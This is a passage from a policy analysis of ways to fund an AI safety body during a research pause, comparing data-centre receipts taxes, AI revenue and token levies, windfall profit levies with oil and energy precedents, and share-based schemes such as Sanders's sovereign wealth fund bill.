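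The tax owed depends heavily on these assumptions. If the law counted a quarter of the building cost each year instead of a fifth, the tax would rise by about $66 million. Congress would therefore have to specify how quickly to write off the equipment and how much profit to add, or each hyperscaler would argue for its own figures.

The white paper limits this rule to the largest companies, such as an operator with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets. The rule would also cover any data centre that sold more than half its services to one customer, if that customer spent at least $2 billion a year on such services. Anthropic spends far more than that and would qualify. The staff would also count a company that controlled a data centre through loans or guarantees. But a firm that used $20 billion of data centres entirely for its own work could report no receipts and owe nothing.

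Taxing the estimate rather than actual sales would give a safety fund steadier revenue during a pause. The estimate depends mostly on what the company has already spent, so a fall in AI sales would hardly change it. Receipts would decline later if owners retired equipment without replacing it.

The staff have not decided how to treat data centres abroad that serve American customers. They would tax services that data centres in space provide to American customers, if necessary by withholding part of the customers' payments.

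### When the tax exceeds the profit

An operator owes a receipts tax whether or not it makes a profit. Michel (2026) illustrates the effect in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, written for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours low taxes. In his example, a $1 billion data centre earns a pre-tax profit of $33 million on revenue of $220 million, a margin of 15 per cent. A 3 per cent receipts tax would cost it $6.6 million, a fifth of that profit.

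The operator already pays other taxes, mostly on property and electricity. Michel uses Tax Foundation estimates for 12 places, which put existing taxes between 24 per cent of profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, and 80 per cent in Santa Clara County, California. Adding Wyden's tax at 3 per cent would raise those shares to 44 and 100 per cent. At a 10 per cent profit margin, total taxes would exceed profit in four of the 12 places. Gallego's 10 per cent tax would cost this operator $22 million, which is two-thirds of its profit at a 15 per cent margin and all of it at 10 per cent, before any other taxes.

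Michel's totals are probably somewhat too high, because American businesses can generally deduct excise taxes from their taxable income. If that applied here, a $6.6 million charge would reduce the operator's federal income tax by about $1.4 million at the 21 per cent rate. The total in Santa Clara would then be about 96 per cent of profit, still far too high to attract much investment.

Exclusions would protect some low-margin operators. If Michel's data centre opened before 2024 and its owner was not among the largest, the white paper would exempt all its original equipment. A new $1 billion facility would not get this exemption and might not count as small. The higher rate for data centres that hyperscalers use could also hurt low-margin firms, because it depends on who uses the computing, not on the operator's profit.

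A lower rate would help more. At 1 per cent, the tax would cost $2.2 million, or 7 per cent of profit, and the total in Santa Clara would be at most 87 per cent. That rate would meet the $1 billion target if taxable receipts reached $100 billion.

Operators might also pass the tax on to their customers. Michel's operator could recover the full cost of a 3 per cent tax by raising its prices by about 3.1 per cent, if it lost no business. This is plausible while demand for computing exceeds supply, especially as most American competitors would owe the same tax. It is less plausible in a research pause, when operators might cut prices to attract customers for idle chips. The Tax Foundation adds that a receipts tax can build up when it applies at several stages of production. An AI company might then pay higher prices because both its cloud supplier and the data centre where the supplier rents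 space had paid the tax.

Levies on electricity and chip-hours also do not vary with profit. At the $10 billion target, the chip-hour levy in the worked example took about 4 per cent of the operator's income, more than Wyden's tax would take at 3 per cent.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers when the 120th Congress opens in January 2027. Every bill from the old Congress lapses, so Salinas and others will have to reintroduce theirs.

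| Measure | Base | Rate | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas, H.R. 10102 | Electricity at sites above 1 MW | 1 cent a kWh | Bill introduced in August |
| Virginia | Electricity, including self-generated power | 1.1 cents a kWh, up to $600 million a year | Law, for two years |
| Warren | Electricity | Not set | Newspaper-style opinion article |
| Wyden | Gross receipts, with a minimum for the largest firms | Not set; higher for hyperscaler use | Discussion draft |
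| Gallego | Gross revenue | 10% | Policy paper |

Wyden's draft has the best position because he will chair the Senate committee that writes tax law. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) says he released it with the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and two other senators. But the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026) lists those three as co-sponsors only of the bill for displaced workers released the same day.

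Akin, a law firm, expects the Democrats to hold 55 or 56 Senate seats, so they would need four or five Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Mayer Brown, another law firm, thinks Congress is unlikely to pass a data-centre tax as a separate law but could attach one to a bill that has to pass. One possible bill is the renewal of the highway programme, for which Congress must find more than $100 billion. If Congress adopted the tax to fund highways, little would be left for a safety fund.

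Ending existing tax breaks for data centres may be easier than creating a new tax, since some Republicans already support it. Warner's bill would stop AI data centres from deducting the full cost of new equipment in the first year, and Akin cites an estimate that this would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. That averages about $3 billion a year, three times the lower target. But the money would go to the Treasury's general budget, and a capacity freeze would eliminate much of it because it depends on new investment.

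## A levy on AI product revenue

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic sells about $67 billion of AI a year, so a 1.5 per cent levy on its sales alone would meet the $1 billion target. Meeting the $10 billion target would require a 15 per cent levy on Anthropic's sales, or about 5 per cent across the industry if total taxable sales were three times Anthropic's. If the law covered only sales to American customers, the rates would have to be higher.

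### What counts as AI revenue

AI companies sell to the public mainly through monthly subscriptions. They also sell model access to software developers, who pay for each request their programs send to a model. Other companies sell AI inside their own products, such as an assistant built into office software. Subscriptions and access fees are easy to find in a company's accounts, but the price of an office suite rarely shows how much of it is for the assistant.

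Companies also resell AI. The maker of a coding tool might pay Anthropic $60 for model access and charge its own customer $100. A 3 per cent levy on both sales would raise $4.80, because the $60 would be taxed twice. If the tool maker could subtract the $1.80 Anthropic had paid, the total would be $3. Taxing only Anthropic would raise $1.80, but far fewer companies would have to pay the levy.

The law also has to define which software counts as AI. Senator Sanders's wealth fund bill refers to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. A threshold like that would leave out spam filters and spelling checkers. But a developer could train a small model on a large model's answers and sell the small one, so the law should count the computing power used to train both.

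Sanders's bill applies only to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI. Under a 3 per cent levy with the same threshold, a company that barely crossed it would go from owing nothing to owing $6 million. Exempting every company's first $200 million would avoid that jump.

### Per token or per dollar

A token is a unit of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. A program called a tokenizer splits each request into tokens before the model processes it, and the model generates its answer one token at a time. Providers usually bill developers per million tokens and charge more for tokens in the answer than for tokens in the request.

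A government could charge a fixed sum per million tokens or take a percentage of the price. At a price of $10 per million tokens, a 50-cent charge and a 5 per cent levy raise the same amount.

| Price per million tokens | 50-cent charge as a share of the price | Amount raised by a 5% levy |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 5% | 50 cents |
| $5 | 10% | 25 cents |
| $1 | 50% | 5 cents |
| $0.25 | 200% | 1.25 cents |

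According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years in a row. At that rate, a $10 price would drop to 5 cents within a year, and the 50-cent charge would be ten times the price.

The average price customers pay can't have fallen nearly that fast. If Anthropic's average price had dropped 200-fold over the year in which its revenue grew fourteenfold, the company would have sold 2,800 times as many tokens while spending only about 2.3 times as much on computing for paying customers. The newsletter's figure more likely describes the cheapest model able to do a given task. Average prices fall more slowly because customers keep moving to newer, more expensive models.

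A training pause would eventually end that movement, while competitors would keep finding cheaper ways to run models of the same quality. A fixed charge could then make up a growing share of the price, unless computing became scarce enough to keep prices up.

The fixed charge protects the safety fund better when prices fall. Suppose a provider sells one trillion tokens at $10 per million, and either levy raises $500,000. If the price drops to $1 and customers buy twice as many tokens, the fixed charge raises $1 million and the percentage levy only $100,000. But the fixed charge then takes half of the provider's revenue. If the provider raised its price to cover the charge, customers would probably not buy twice as many tokens.

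Subscriptions make a fixed charge harder to apply, because they have no price per token. If one subscriber on a $20 monthly plan uses 1 million tokens a month and another uses 20 million, a charge of 50 cents per million tokens costs the provider 50 cents for the first and $10 for the second. A 5 per cent levy on revenue costs it $1 for each.

Token counts also vary by language. The AI Daily Brief reports that Mandarin text takes two to three times as many tokens as English, and text in some less common languages takes 10 to 15 times as many. A passage that incurs a 50-cent charge in English could incur $5 to $7.50 in one of those languages. Customers who pay by the token already pay more for these languages, so a percentage levy would not remove the difference, but it would not add to it for subscribers.

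Companies could also change what counts as a token. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, told Bloomberg Tax that it is hard to identify one token when software can divide and rearrange data in endless ways. A provider that made its tokens twice as long would halve its bill under a fixed charge per token without changing its service, while its bill under a percentage levy would stay the same.

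### H.R. 10044

Representative Greg Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 10044, on 6 August 2026. Its official purpose is to tax "artificial intelligence token usage", but both of its tax calculations take a percentage of a dollar value.

The tax would apply to certain companies that develop a large foundation model, modify one or sell access to one, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a bill-tracking service's summary. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that companies can adapt to many tasks. Some research and non-profit uses are exempt. Each year, a covered company would calculate two amounts and pay the larger:

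token amount = market value of tokens processed × 2%

transaction amount = (payments for AI services + related-party transactions) × 3%

Related-party transactions are dealings between affiliated companies. If the tax ignored them, a developer could supply a model to its own subsidiary for $1 million and let the subsidiary earn $100 million from software that uses the model. The developer might then owe tax on only the $1 million.

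A hypothetical company receives $10 billion for AI services and has $1 billion in related-party transactions. The tokens it sells are worth $10 billion at market prices. Its free users and staff also use tokens, worth either $2 billion or $8 billion.

| | $2 billion of free and in-house tokens | $8 billion of free and in-house tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Token amount | 2% of $12 billion = $240 million | 2% of $18 billion = $360 million |
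| Transaction amount | 3% of $11 billion = $330 million | 3% of $11 billion = $330 million |
| Tax owed | $330 million | $360 million |

The token rate is lower, so the token amount is larger only if the tokens are worth more than $16.5 billion, which is one and a half times the value of the transactions.

In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar said he wanted the two calculations to stop companies from gaming the tax by redefining a token. But redefinition would achieve little under this formula anyway, because a company that made its tokens twice as long would have half as many, each worth about twice as much.

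The token amount is more useful for taxing AI that nobody pays for, but accounts of the bill differ on whether it would cover such use. PRIA describes a tax on tokens "processed", which would include free and in-house use. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, refers to the tokens that companies "sell". If only sold tokens counted, the company in the table would owe $330 million in both cases. The token amount could still matter for cheap subscriptions. If a subscriber on a $20 plan used $100 worth of tokens, the token amount would be $2 and the transaction amount 60 cents.

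The rates of 2 and 3 per cent apply while unemployment is 5 per cent or less, and they increase when it is higher. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which also counts people who have given up looking for work because they think there is none. A safety fund would need a different trigger, since a pause could reduce AI sales without raising unemployment.

At the starting rate of 3 per cent, Anthropic alone would owe about $2 billion a year, twice the lower target, if the tax covered all its sales. Serena Booth, a Brown University computer scientist quoted in the press release, therefore seems too pessimistic when she says the tax will raise little if AI does not replace many jobs.

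The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. A government might declare an emergency to impose a training pause, so a levy for safety work should either omit this power or bar its use during a pause.

Open-weight models need separate treatment because people may use them without paying a seller, which leaves no sale to tax. Under H.R. 10044, the company that deploys the model would owe the tax, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. A company could claim that AI had helped it grow without hiring, and tax officials would then have to estimate how many people it would otherwise have employed. A safety levy would not need that estimate because it would not have to depend on workforce costs.

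### The Cuban and Steyer proposals

The investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal token tax in May 2026, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site. Commercial AI providers would pay less than 50 cents per million tokens, and the money would reduce federal debt or help workers displaced by AI. Cuban expected the tax to raise about $10 billion a year at first.

At the full 50 cents, that would require 20 quadrillion taxable tokens a year. At an average price of $3 per million, those tokens would sell for $60 billion, a little less than Anthropic's annual revenue pace. The forecast is plausible in scale, but the tax would equal a sixth of the price. Cuban also wanted the tax to encourage companies to use fewer tokens and less electricity, and it would raise less revenue if they did.

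Tom Steyer proposed a levy of "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data" while running for governor of California. Bloomberg Tax reports that he did not say what fraction, so the revenue from his plan can't be estimated. If the unit is a token, the fraction would have to be tiny. A hundredth of a cent per token is $100 per million tokens, which is ten times the price of a model that sells for $10 per million. Cuban's upper limit is one twenty-thousandth of a cent per token, or 50 cents per million.

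Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3 per cent tax on revenue from model use, Osmonbekov reports. Because the tax would be a percentage of revenue, no one would need to count tokens, although Bloomberg Tax groups it with Steyer's idea as a token tax.

### Who would check the figures

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a token tax that cloud companies would help to enforce. The tax is a percentage of the customer's bill, so at 10 per cent an AI company would owe 10 cents on a $1 charge. They prefer this to a tax on calculations because software keeps getting more efficient. If a company halved the calculations needed to produce 1,000 tokens, it would halve its tax on calculations while giving customers the same answer.

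The cloud company that runs the model would check how many tokens it had processed, confirm the tax and report it to the government. It would try up to three methods, moving to the next only if the previous one failed:

1. In a black-box audit, it compares the AI company's reported token count with its own records, without examining the model's inner workings.
2. Under a norm tax, an idea borrowed from Norway, it assumes that each request used the average number of tokens for that type of model.
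3. In a white-box audit, the AI company has to show outside auditors how the model produced its answers.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that black-box audits and norm taxes are still unsolved problems, so a government that adopted the scheme now would have to rely on white-box audits. AI companies would probably resist these to protect their trade secrets. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's rating of the token tax as highly auditable.

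A black-box audit can fail because the AI company knows more than the cloud company. There are often several valid ways to split the same text into tokens, and the AI company can report the lowest count. It can also leave out hidden reasoning tokens, which a model writes while working out its answer. Irwin and colleagues suggest research into watermarks and secure hardware that could confirm the count.

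The norm tax has a different weakness. If the average request uses 2,000 tokens, a company whose requests use 5,000 could report 2,000 without arousing suspicion. Setting the norm well above the average would give companies more reason to keep honest records, much as the 10 per cent default charge does for imported chemicals.

The cloud company may not be neutral either. Google runs its own models in its own data centres, and both Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, which is also their customer. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company that both develops and hosts a model, but that company would be checking its own figures.

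The government can avoid most of these problems by auditing payments instead of tokens. Tax officials can compare an AI company's reported sales with its bank records and its customers' accounts. A listed company that hid sales from the tax office would also have to hide them from its shareholders or explain the difference. The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026) describes a further check that would require anyone who bought more than $25 million of AI to tell the Internal Revenue Service. Officials would need token counts only where no money changed hands.

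Irwin and colleagues would also exempt AI that businesses buy for their own operations, so that the tax fell only on final consumers. Steyer's campaign instead wanted to tax large-scale corporate use and spare consumers. Many economists object to taxing what businesses buy, because it can push businesses towards less efficient ways of working, and would rather tax profits. Casar replied in the TaxProf Blog excerpt that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, and in Common Dreams that his tax would raise money even before AI companies made a profit.

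Exempting businesses would deprive a safety fund of too much revenue. About a quarter of Anthropic's revenue comes from five customers, which are almost certainly businesses. A 1.5 per cent levy on all sales would distort business decisions only slightly, whereas a levy on consumers alone would need a much higher rate to raise the same amount.

### Bundles, free use and private models

**Bundling.** Suppose a company sells office software for $40 a month, an AI assistant for $20, or both together for $50. It could claim that the assistant accounts for only $1 of the $50 and pay 3 cents under a 3 per cent levy. The law should divide the $50 in proportion to the products' separate prices. The assistant's share would then be a third, or $16.67, and the levy 50 cents. If the company stopped selling the assistant on its own, officials could use the price of a similar product. They could tax the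 whole $50 if the company gave them no basis for dividing it.

Sanders's bill would make large companies separate their AI operations from the rest of their business within 90 days, because the public would own shares only in the AI business. A revenue levy would only require companies to keep separate accounts for their AI operations.

**Free and advertising-funded use.** The levy should cover income from advertising shown beside a free chatbot's answers. If there is no advertising, a government could value the tokens at the price of the company's cheapest comparable paid model. A service that processed 100 trillion free tokens a year, at $2 per million, would have a taxable value of $200 million and owe $6 million at 3 per cent. This charge might lead companies to limit free access, so a government could exempt small free services at little cost to the fund.

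**In-house use.** The levy could value staff use of a company's own model at the price outside customers pay. If the company doesn't sell that model, the law could use the cost of computing plus a normal profit margin, much as Wyden's data-centre proposal does for the largest operators. The safety fund should not depend on this money during a research pause, because much of AI developers' in-house use is research that the pause would stop.

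A business that spends $10 million a year on model access could avoid a 3 per cent levy by running an open-weight model itself, but the $300,000 it saved would rarely pay for the servers and engineers it needed. If tokens cost $1 per million and the levy were 50 cents per million, it would save $5 million, which might well justify switching. Cuban's exemption for open-source models would make switching easier still, because customers could avoid his tax by using an open-source model that another company hosts. A company that hosts open-weight models for paying customers should owe the same percentage as any other seller.

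A revenue levy would not cover large private users. Irwin and colleagues suggest finding them through an international registry of advanced chips, much like the one pause inspectors would need. A government could charge these users by the chip-hour and exempt anyone with only a few chips. Companies that paid the revenue levy could subtract it from their chip-hour bill, so they would not pay twice for the same use.

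**Foreign sellers.** Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, objected that Cuban's tax would make foreign models more attractive. The AI Daily Brief also expects American businesses to send more of their requests abroad if only domestic providers pay. The levy should therefore depend on where the customer is, and a business that buys from an unregistered foreign seller should have to pay it directly. The purchase reports in Sanders's bill would help officials find the largest of these purchases. His bill also has rules to stop AI companies from moving their headquarters abroad to escape the tax, but such a move would not reduce a levy based on the customer's location.

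Luckey also warned that a token tax would lead the government to build a system for tracking all AI use. A percentage levy would be less intrusive. For most sales, officials would need to know only who paid whom and how much.

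## A levy on windfall profits

Companies that are losing money owe no windfall levy, so a government can tax windfall profits at a higher rate than revenue without pushing weak companies into bankruptcy. But profits vary more than sales, so a safety fund's income would be less steady.

### The formula

levy = rate × (profit − normal return × capital)

Profit is a company's revenue minus its running costs, before interest. Capital is the money shareholders and lenders have put into the business. The law sets the normal return as a percentage of capital, and a company that earns less owes nothing.

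The table applies a 10 per cent rate and a 10 per cent normal return to two hypothetical companies. The developer's loss and computing costs are double Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026, but its capital is an assumption. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Profit | Capital | Normal return | Windfall profit | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 120 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 11 |
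| Developer, still training | −1.4 | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer, no R&D computing costs | 10.4 | 40 | 4 | 6.4 | 0.64 |
| Developer, still paying half of those costs | 4.5 | 40 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The chip maker's levy alone would meet the $10 billion target. The developer would owe $640 million if a research pause eliminated its entire $11.8 billion bill for R&D computing. If its contracts required it to keep paying half of that bill, its levy would fall by more than 90 per cent, because most of its remaining profit would count as a normal return.

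The definition of capital matters almost as much as the rate. If the law counted the $81 billion from Anthropic's stock market debut as capital, a 10 per cent normal return would exempt another $8.1 billion of profit a year, more than the developer's whole windfall in the table. The law should therefore exclude cash that a company has not yet put to use. It should also exclude goodwill, the amount by which a takeover's price exceeds the value of the assets acquired, because otherwise companies could enlarge their capital by buying one another.

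### Where the profits are

Chip makers have the clearest windfalls. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia made an operating profit of about $81 billion on revenue of about $130 billion. Its assets were worth about $112 billion, so even exempting a 10 per cent return on them, or $11 billion, would have left about $70 billion to tax. A levy of 1.4 per cent on that amount would have raised about $1 billion, and a levy of 14 per cent about $10 billion.

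Hyperscalers are also very profitable, but much of their profit has little to do with AI. Microsoft's operating profit was about $128 billion in the year to June 2025, and it came partly from Windows, Office and ordinary cloud services. Hyperscalers can also report large profits while running short of cash. A company that pays $50 billion for servers and expects them to last five years records a cost of only $10 billion in the first year. Capital spending already takes about all of some hyperscalers' operating cash, so they might have to borrow to pay a levy on their reported profits.

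OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit, so a levy on AI windfalls before a pause would fall mainly on Nvidia. Smaller amounts would come from other chip companies and from whatever share of hyperscalers' profits officials could attribute to AI.

### Past losses and large deductions

A developer that became profitable during a pause might still owe nothing for years. American companies can carry past losses forward indefinitely and use them to cancel up to 80 per cent of each later year's taxable income. Suppose the developer in the table enters a five-year pause with $20 billion of past losses and then earns a windfall profit of $6.4 billion a year. The table shows the levy it would owe under three rules, in millions of dollars.

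| Rule for past losses | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduct without limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 560 | 640 | 1,200 |
| Deduct up to 80% of windfall profit | 128 | 128 | 128 | 176 | 640 | 1,200 |
| No deduction | 640 | 640 | 640 | 640 | 640 | 3,200 |

The 80 per cent limit collects some money earlier but raises nothing extra over the five years. Barring past losses raises far more. Developers could reasonably object that they ran up those losses building the models that now earn the profit. As a compromise, a government could add past research spending to capital, which would give the developer a normal return on the $20 billion. At a 10 per cent return, that would exempt $2 billion a year and leave a levy of $440 million.

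American companies can also deduct domestic research costs, and the full price of much of their new equipment, in the year they spend the money. With a full first-year deduction, a hyperscaler that earned $100 billion a year before equipment costs and bought $120 billion of servers would have a taxable loss of $20 billion. If a pause cut its purchases to $40 billion, it would have a taxable profit of $60 billion, and a 10 per cent levy would raise $6 billion. A levy with this deduction would raise little while the industry was expanding and much more once it stopped.

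That pattern is useful for a safety fund only if the law includes two other rules. Hyperscalers should not be able to carry forward losses from before the pause, or they would use them to offset the new profit. The law should also not subtract a normal return on equipment whose full cost a company has already deducted, because the early tax saving from deducting the cost at once is worth roughly as much as subtracting the normal return would be.

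### How a pause could create and destroy windfalls

Companies already selling frontier models when a pause begins would no longer have to worry about a rival training a better one. They could keep prices higher than competition would otherwise have allowed while spending much less on research. A new company could not enter the market by building a stronger model, because that would be illegal.

In a capacity freeze, data-centre owners might gain more than developers. If scarcity raised the rent from $2 to $3 per H100-equivalent hour, the owner of the 40,000-chip data centre described earlier would earn another $613 million a year without adding any chips. A 10 per cent windfall levy would collect $61 million of that.

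There is a good argument for taxing these gains, since they would come from the law rather than from anything the companies had done. But the same pause would hurt the chip makers, whose profits are much larger. Suppose the chip maker in the first table has $200 billion in revenue, $50 billion in manufacturing costs that vary with sales, and $30 billion in fixed costs.

| Change in chip sales | Profit | Windfall profit | Levy | Fall in levy |
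|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120 billion | $110 billion | $11 billion | None |
| Down by one third | $70 billion | $60 billion | $6 billion | 45% |
| Down by two-thirds | $20 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | 91% |

Revenue from the levy falls faster than chip sales because fixed costs and the normal return stay the same. If chip sales fell by a third, about eight developers would each have to pay $640 million to replace the lost $5 billion. A narrow pause might not produce even one developer paying that much if open-weight models caught up.

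Some windfall taxes compare a company's profit with its own past profits instead of its capital. In 2022 the European Union adopted a temporary levy on energy companies' profits above 120 per cent of their average over the previous four years. This method would work badly in a pause. A chip maker whose profit had fallen from $120 billion to $70 billion would owe nothing, even if it still earned a 70 per cent return on its capital. Meanwhile, a developer with a history of losses would owe the levy on nearly all of its profit as soon as it made any.

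### The American oil tax of 1980

The United States once taxed a windfall that its own policy had created. It controlled domestic oil prices in the 1970s, and ending those controls would let producers charge the much higher world price for oil they were already pumping. The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* explains that Congress considered the extra income unearned and agreed to tax it as part of a compromise over decontrol.

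Despite its name, the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax was an excise on price. A producer owed a percentage of the difference between each barrel's selling price and a base price that rose with inflation. The refiner that bought the oil usually withheld the tax from its payment to the producer. Major companies paid 70 per cent on most oil from older fields. At the 1980 world price of $32.37 and a base of $12.81, the tax was $13.69 a barrel. By 1988 the price had fallen to $13.25 and the base had risen to $19.54, so no tax was due.

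The forecasters had expected prices to keep rising. Their forecasts date from when the tax began, and the receipts are counted before subtracting any revenue lost from other taxes.

| Fiscal year | Forecast | Receipts | Receipts as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $21.0 billion | $16.9 billion | 81% |
| 1982 | $32.3 billion | $22.0 billion | 68% |
| 1984 | $37.1 billion | $8.1 billion | 22% |
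| 1986 | $40.9 billion | $8.9 billion | 22% |
| 1987 | $52.5 billion | $15 million | Almost nothing |
| 1980–1990 | $393 billion | $80 billion | 20% |

Falling oil prices and rising base prices both reduced the tax, as did a decline in domestic production. Because the tax applied only to the gap between the oil price and the base price, a modest fall in the oil price had a large effect. A 25 per cent drop from the 1980 price would have cut the tax on a barrel of older oil by 41 per cent. Congress also reduced some rates and added exemptions in 1981, which the original forecast did not anticipate.

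The forecasts improved little with experience. By mid-1984, officials knew that prices had been falling for several years, yet their revised projection in an IRS document was still $19.8 billion in net revenue for fiscal 1984 to 1989. The actual amount was about $10 billion, according to Congressional Research Service figures, although the two sources may define net revenue slightly differently.

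The government kept only about $38 billion of the $80 billion it collected. Producers could deduct the tax from their taxable income, which cost the Treasury about $37 billion in income tax. Another $5.5 billion came from oil in which the government owned a share, so it was largely paying itself. A windfall levy on AI could have a smaller version of this problem. If companies could deduct the levy from income taxed at 21 per cent, each $1 billion paid into the safety fund would cost the general budget $210 million.

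The tax also discouraged drilling, because it reduced what a company earned from each extra barrel. The Congressional Research Service estimates that it cut domestic output by 1.2 to 8 per cent from 1980 to 1988, depending on how strongly producers responded to price. The agency argues that a surcharge on producers' actual profits would have had little effect on output in the short run but would have driven investment away over time.

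Congress repealed the windfall profit tax in August 1988. By then it was raising almost nothing, but companies still had to file paperwork, as the US Department of Energy's *The Windfall Profit Tax* complained. A safety fund that relied on a similar levy would have run short about four years into a pause.

### Energy and bank levies in the 2020s

Britain's Energy Profits Levy, which began in May 2022, is closer to a real profit tax. It adds a surcharge to the ordinary tax on profits from North Sea oil and gas, but it doesn't subtract a normal return, so companies pay it on ordinary profits as well as exceptional ones. Of the annual receipts below, the first two come from the British tax authority HMRC's *Government revenues from oil and gas production September 2025* (2025) and the third from the accountancy firm RSM UK's *Higher oil price drives hike in fuel duty revenues* (2026).

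| Year to March | Rate | Receipts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 35% | £3.6 billion |
| 2025 | 35%, then 38% from November 2024 | £2.9 billion |
| 2026 | 38% | £2.5 billion |

Receipts fell by about 30 per cent in two years even though the rate went up. HMRC attributes the first year's fall in total North Sea revenue to lower energy prices and lower production. Higher prices have since brought only a partial recovery. RSM UK's *Energy profit levy revenues show year-on-year decrease despite oil price hikes* (2026) puts receipts at £762 million for July 2026, up from £716 million in January but down from £928 million in July 2025.

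The levy has still raised more than £11 billion since 2022 and was forecast to raise another £8.5 billion over the following six years, according to a Treasury minister's answer to Parliament (Tomlinson, 2025, *Offshore Industry*). Two of its rules would suit an AI levy. Companies can't use losses from before the levy to reduce it, and they can't deduct interest, which stops them from borrowing heavily to shrink their bills.

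The levy's early investment allowance would suit a pause much less well. A company that invested £100 could deduct £180, which saved it £45 in tax at the 25 per cent rate. The government has since abolished this allowance for most new investment. A similar allowance in an AI levy would use money meant for safety work to pay part of the cost of new data centres.

The levy's terms have also been unstable. The government first set it to expire at the end of 2025, then moved the date to 2028, 2029 and finally 2030, according to *Oil and gas revenues*, a guide from the OBR, Britain's independent budget forecaster. LSE's *Institute responds to potential premature removal of energy profits levy* notes that the levy and other taxes together take 78 per cent of profits, the same share as in Norway. Offshore Energies UK, the industry's lobby group, claims in *Six months on* (2026) that bringing in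 the levy's planned successor early would lead to £50 billion of investment.

The successor returns to the American method of 1980. Under draft legislation in the UK government's *Oil and Gas* (2026), companies would pay 35 per cent of their revenue above $90 a barrel for oil or 90 pence a therm for gas, and both thresholds would rise with inflation. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that oil peaked at $95 in the second quarter of 2026. The charge at that price would have been $1.75 a barrel. Markets expected the price to fall to just above $70 by late 2028 and stay near that level. The levy is due to start by April 2030 and would raise nothing from oil at that price.

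Spain also based its windfall levies on sales. It charged large energy companies 1.2 per cent of their turnover and large banks 4.8 per cent of their income from interest and fees. The two levies raised about €2.9 billion in 2023. Legislators seem to find a price or a sales figure easier to tax than an exceptional profit, which they have to define first.

The quickest method is to raise an existing tax on profits. In October 2026, Britain raised its surcharge on bank profits from 3 to 6 per cent for 15 months from January, because banks had gained from higher interest rates (Daily Sabah's *UK budget lifts tax on bank profits to extend energy support* (2026)). The Irish Times' *UK to hike taxes on banks to pay for energy bill cuts* (2026) reports that the money will fund £100 payments to 20 million households. A short surcharge is better suited to a one-off payment like that than to a safety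 agency with permanent staff.

### The Windfall Clause

Companies could also commit in advance to giving away part of any extreme profit for the benefit of humanity, as *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020) proposes. The commitment would cost little to make, because few companies expect to earn that much, and it would become valuable only if one company captured an enormous share of the gains from AI.

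The paper measures profit as a share of world output. In its illustrative schedule, a company gives nothing on profit up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profit between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent of profit between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of anything above that. If world output is $120 trillion, the first $120 billion of profit is exempt. A company with a profit of $200 billion would give $800 million, and one with $2 trillion would give about $171 billion.

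Those thresholds make sense for distributing a vast fortune, but not for paying inspectors. A single company would need a profit of $220 billion to provide $1 billion a year. The chip maker in the first table would give nothing even before a pause, and the developers are much further from the threshold. Companies could also decline to sign. Lower thresholds would raise money sooner but give companies less reason to volunteer.

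### Sanders's payment in shares

Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would take shares instead of cash. An AI company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the government, which would then own half of the company. The company would pay no cash, so even a developer with large losses could afford the tax. If the company later issued more shares, including to its staff, it would have to issue the same number to the government.

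The US Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) would let Congress spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs. A fund worth $1 trillion could provide almost $50 billion a year, five times the higher target. But companies that are still losing money rarely pay dividends. If the fund's shares paid dividends of 0.5 per cent a year, it would receive only $5 billion in cash.

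Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* says it is unclear where the rest would come from, because the fund can't sell its shares. But the bill says only that no payment may *require* a sale, which seems to leave the fund's managers free to sell. They would still have to sell AI shares during a pause, when investors might not want them. If the pause cut the fund's value by 60 per cent, the most Congress could spend would fall from $50 billion to $20 billion.

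A safety fund would also have to compete for the money every year. The bill lists direct payments to the public, health care, education, housing and a healthy environment as uses, but not AI safety. The managers of the bill's fund would have to promote public safety, among other goals, when voting its shares and choosing company directors. They might use those votes to make a company spend more on safety, but this would not pay for independent inspectors.

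### Shifting profits, splitting businesses and raising costs

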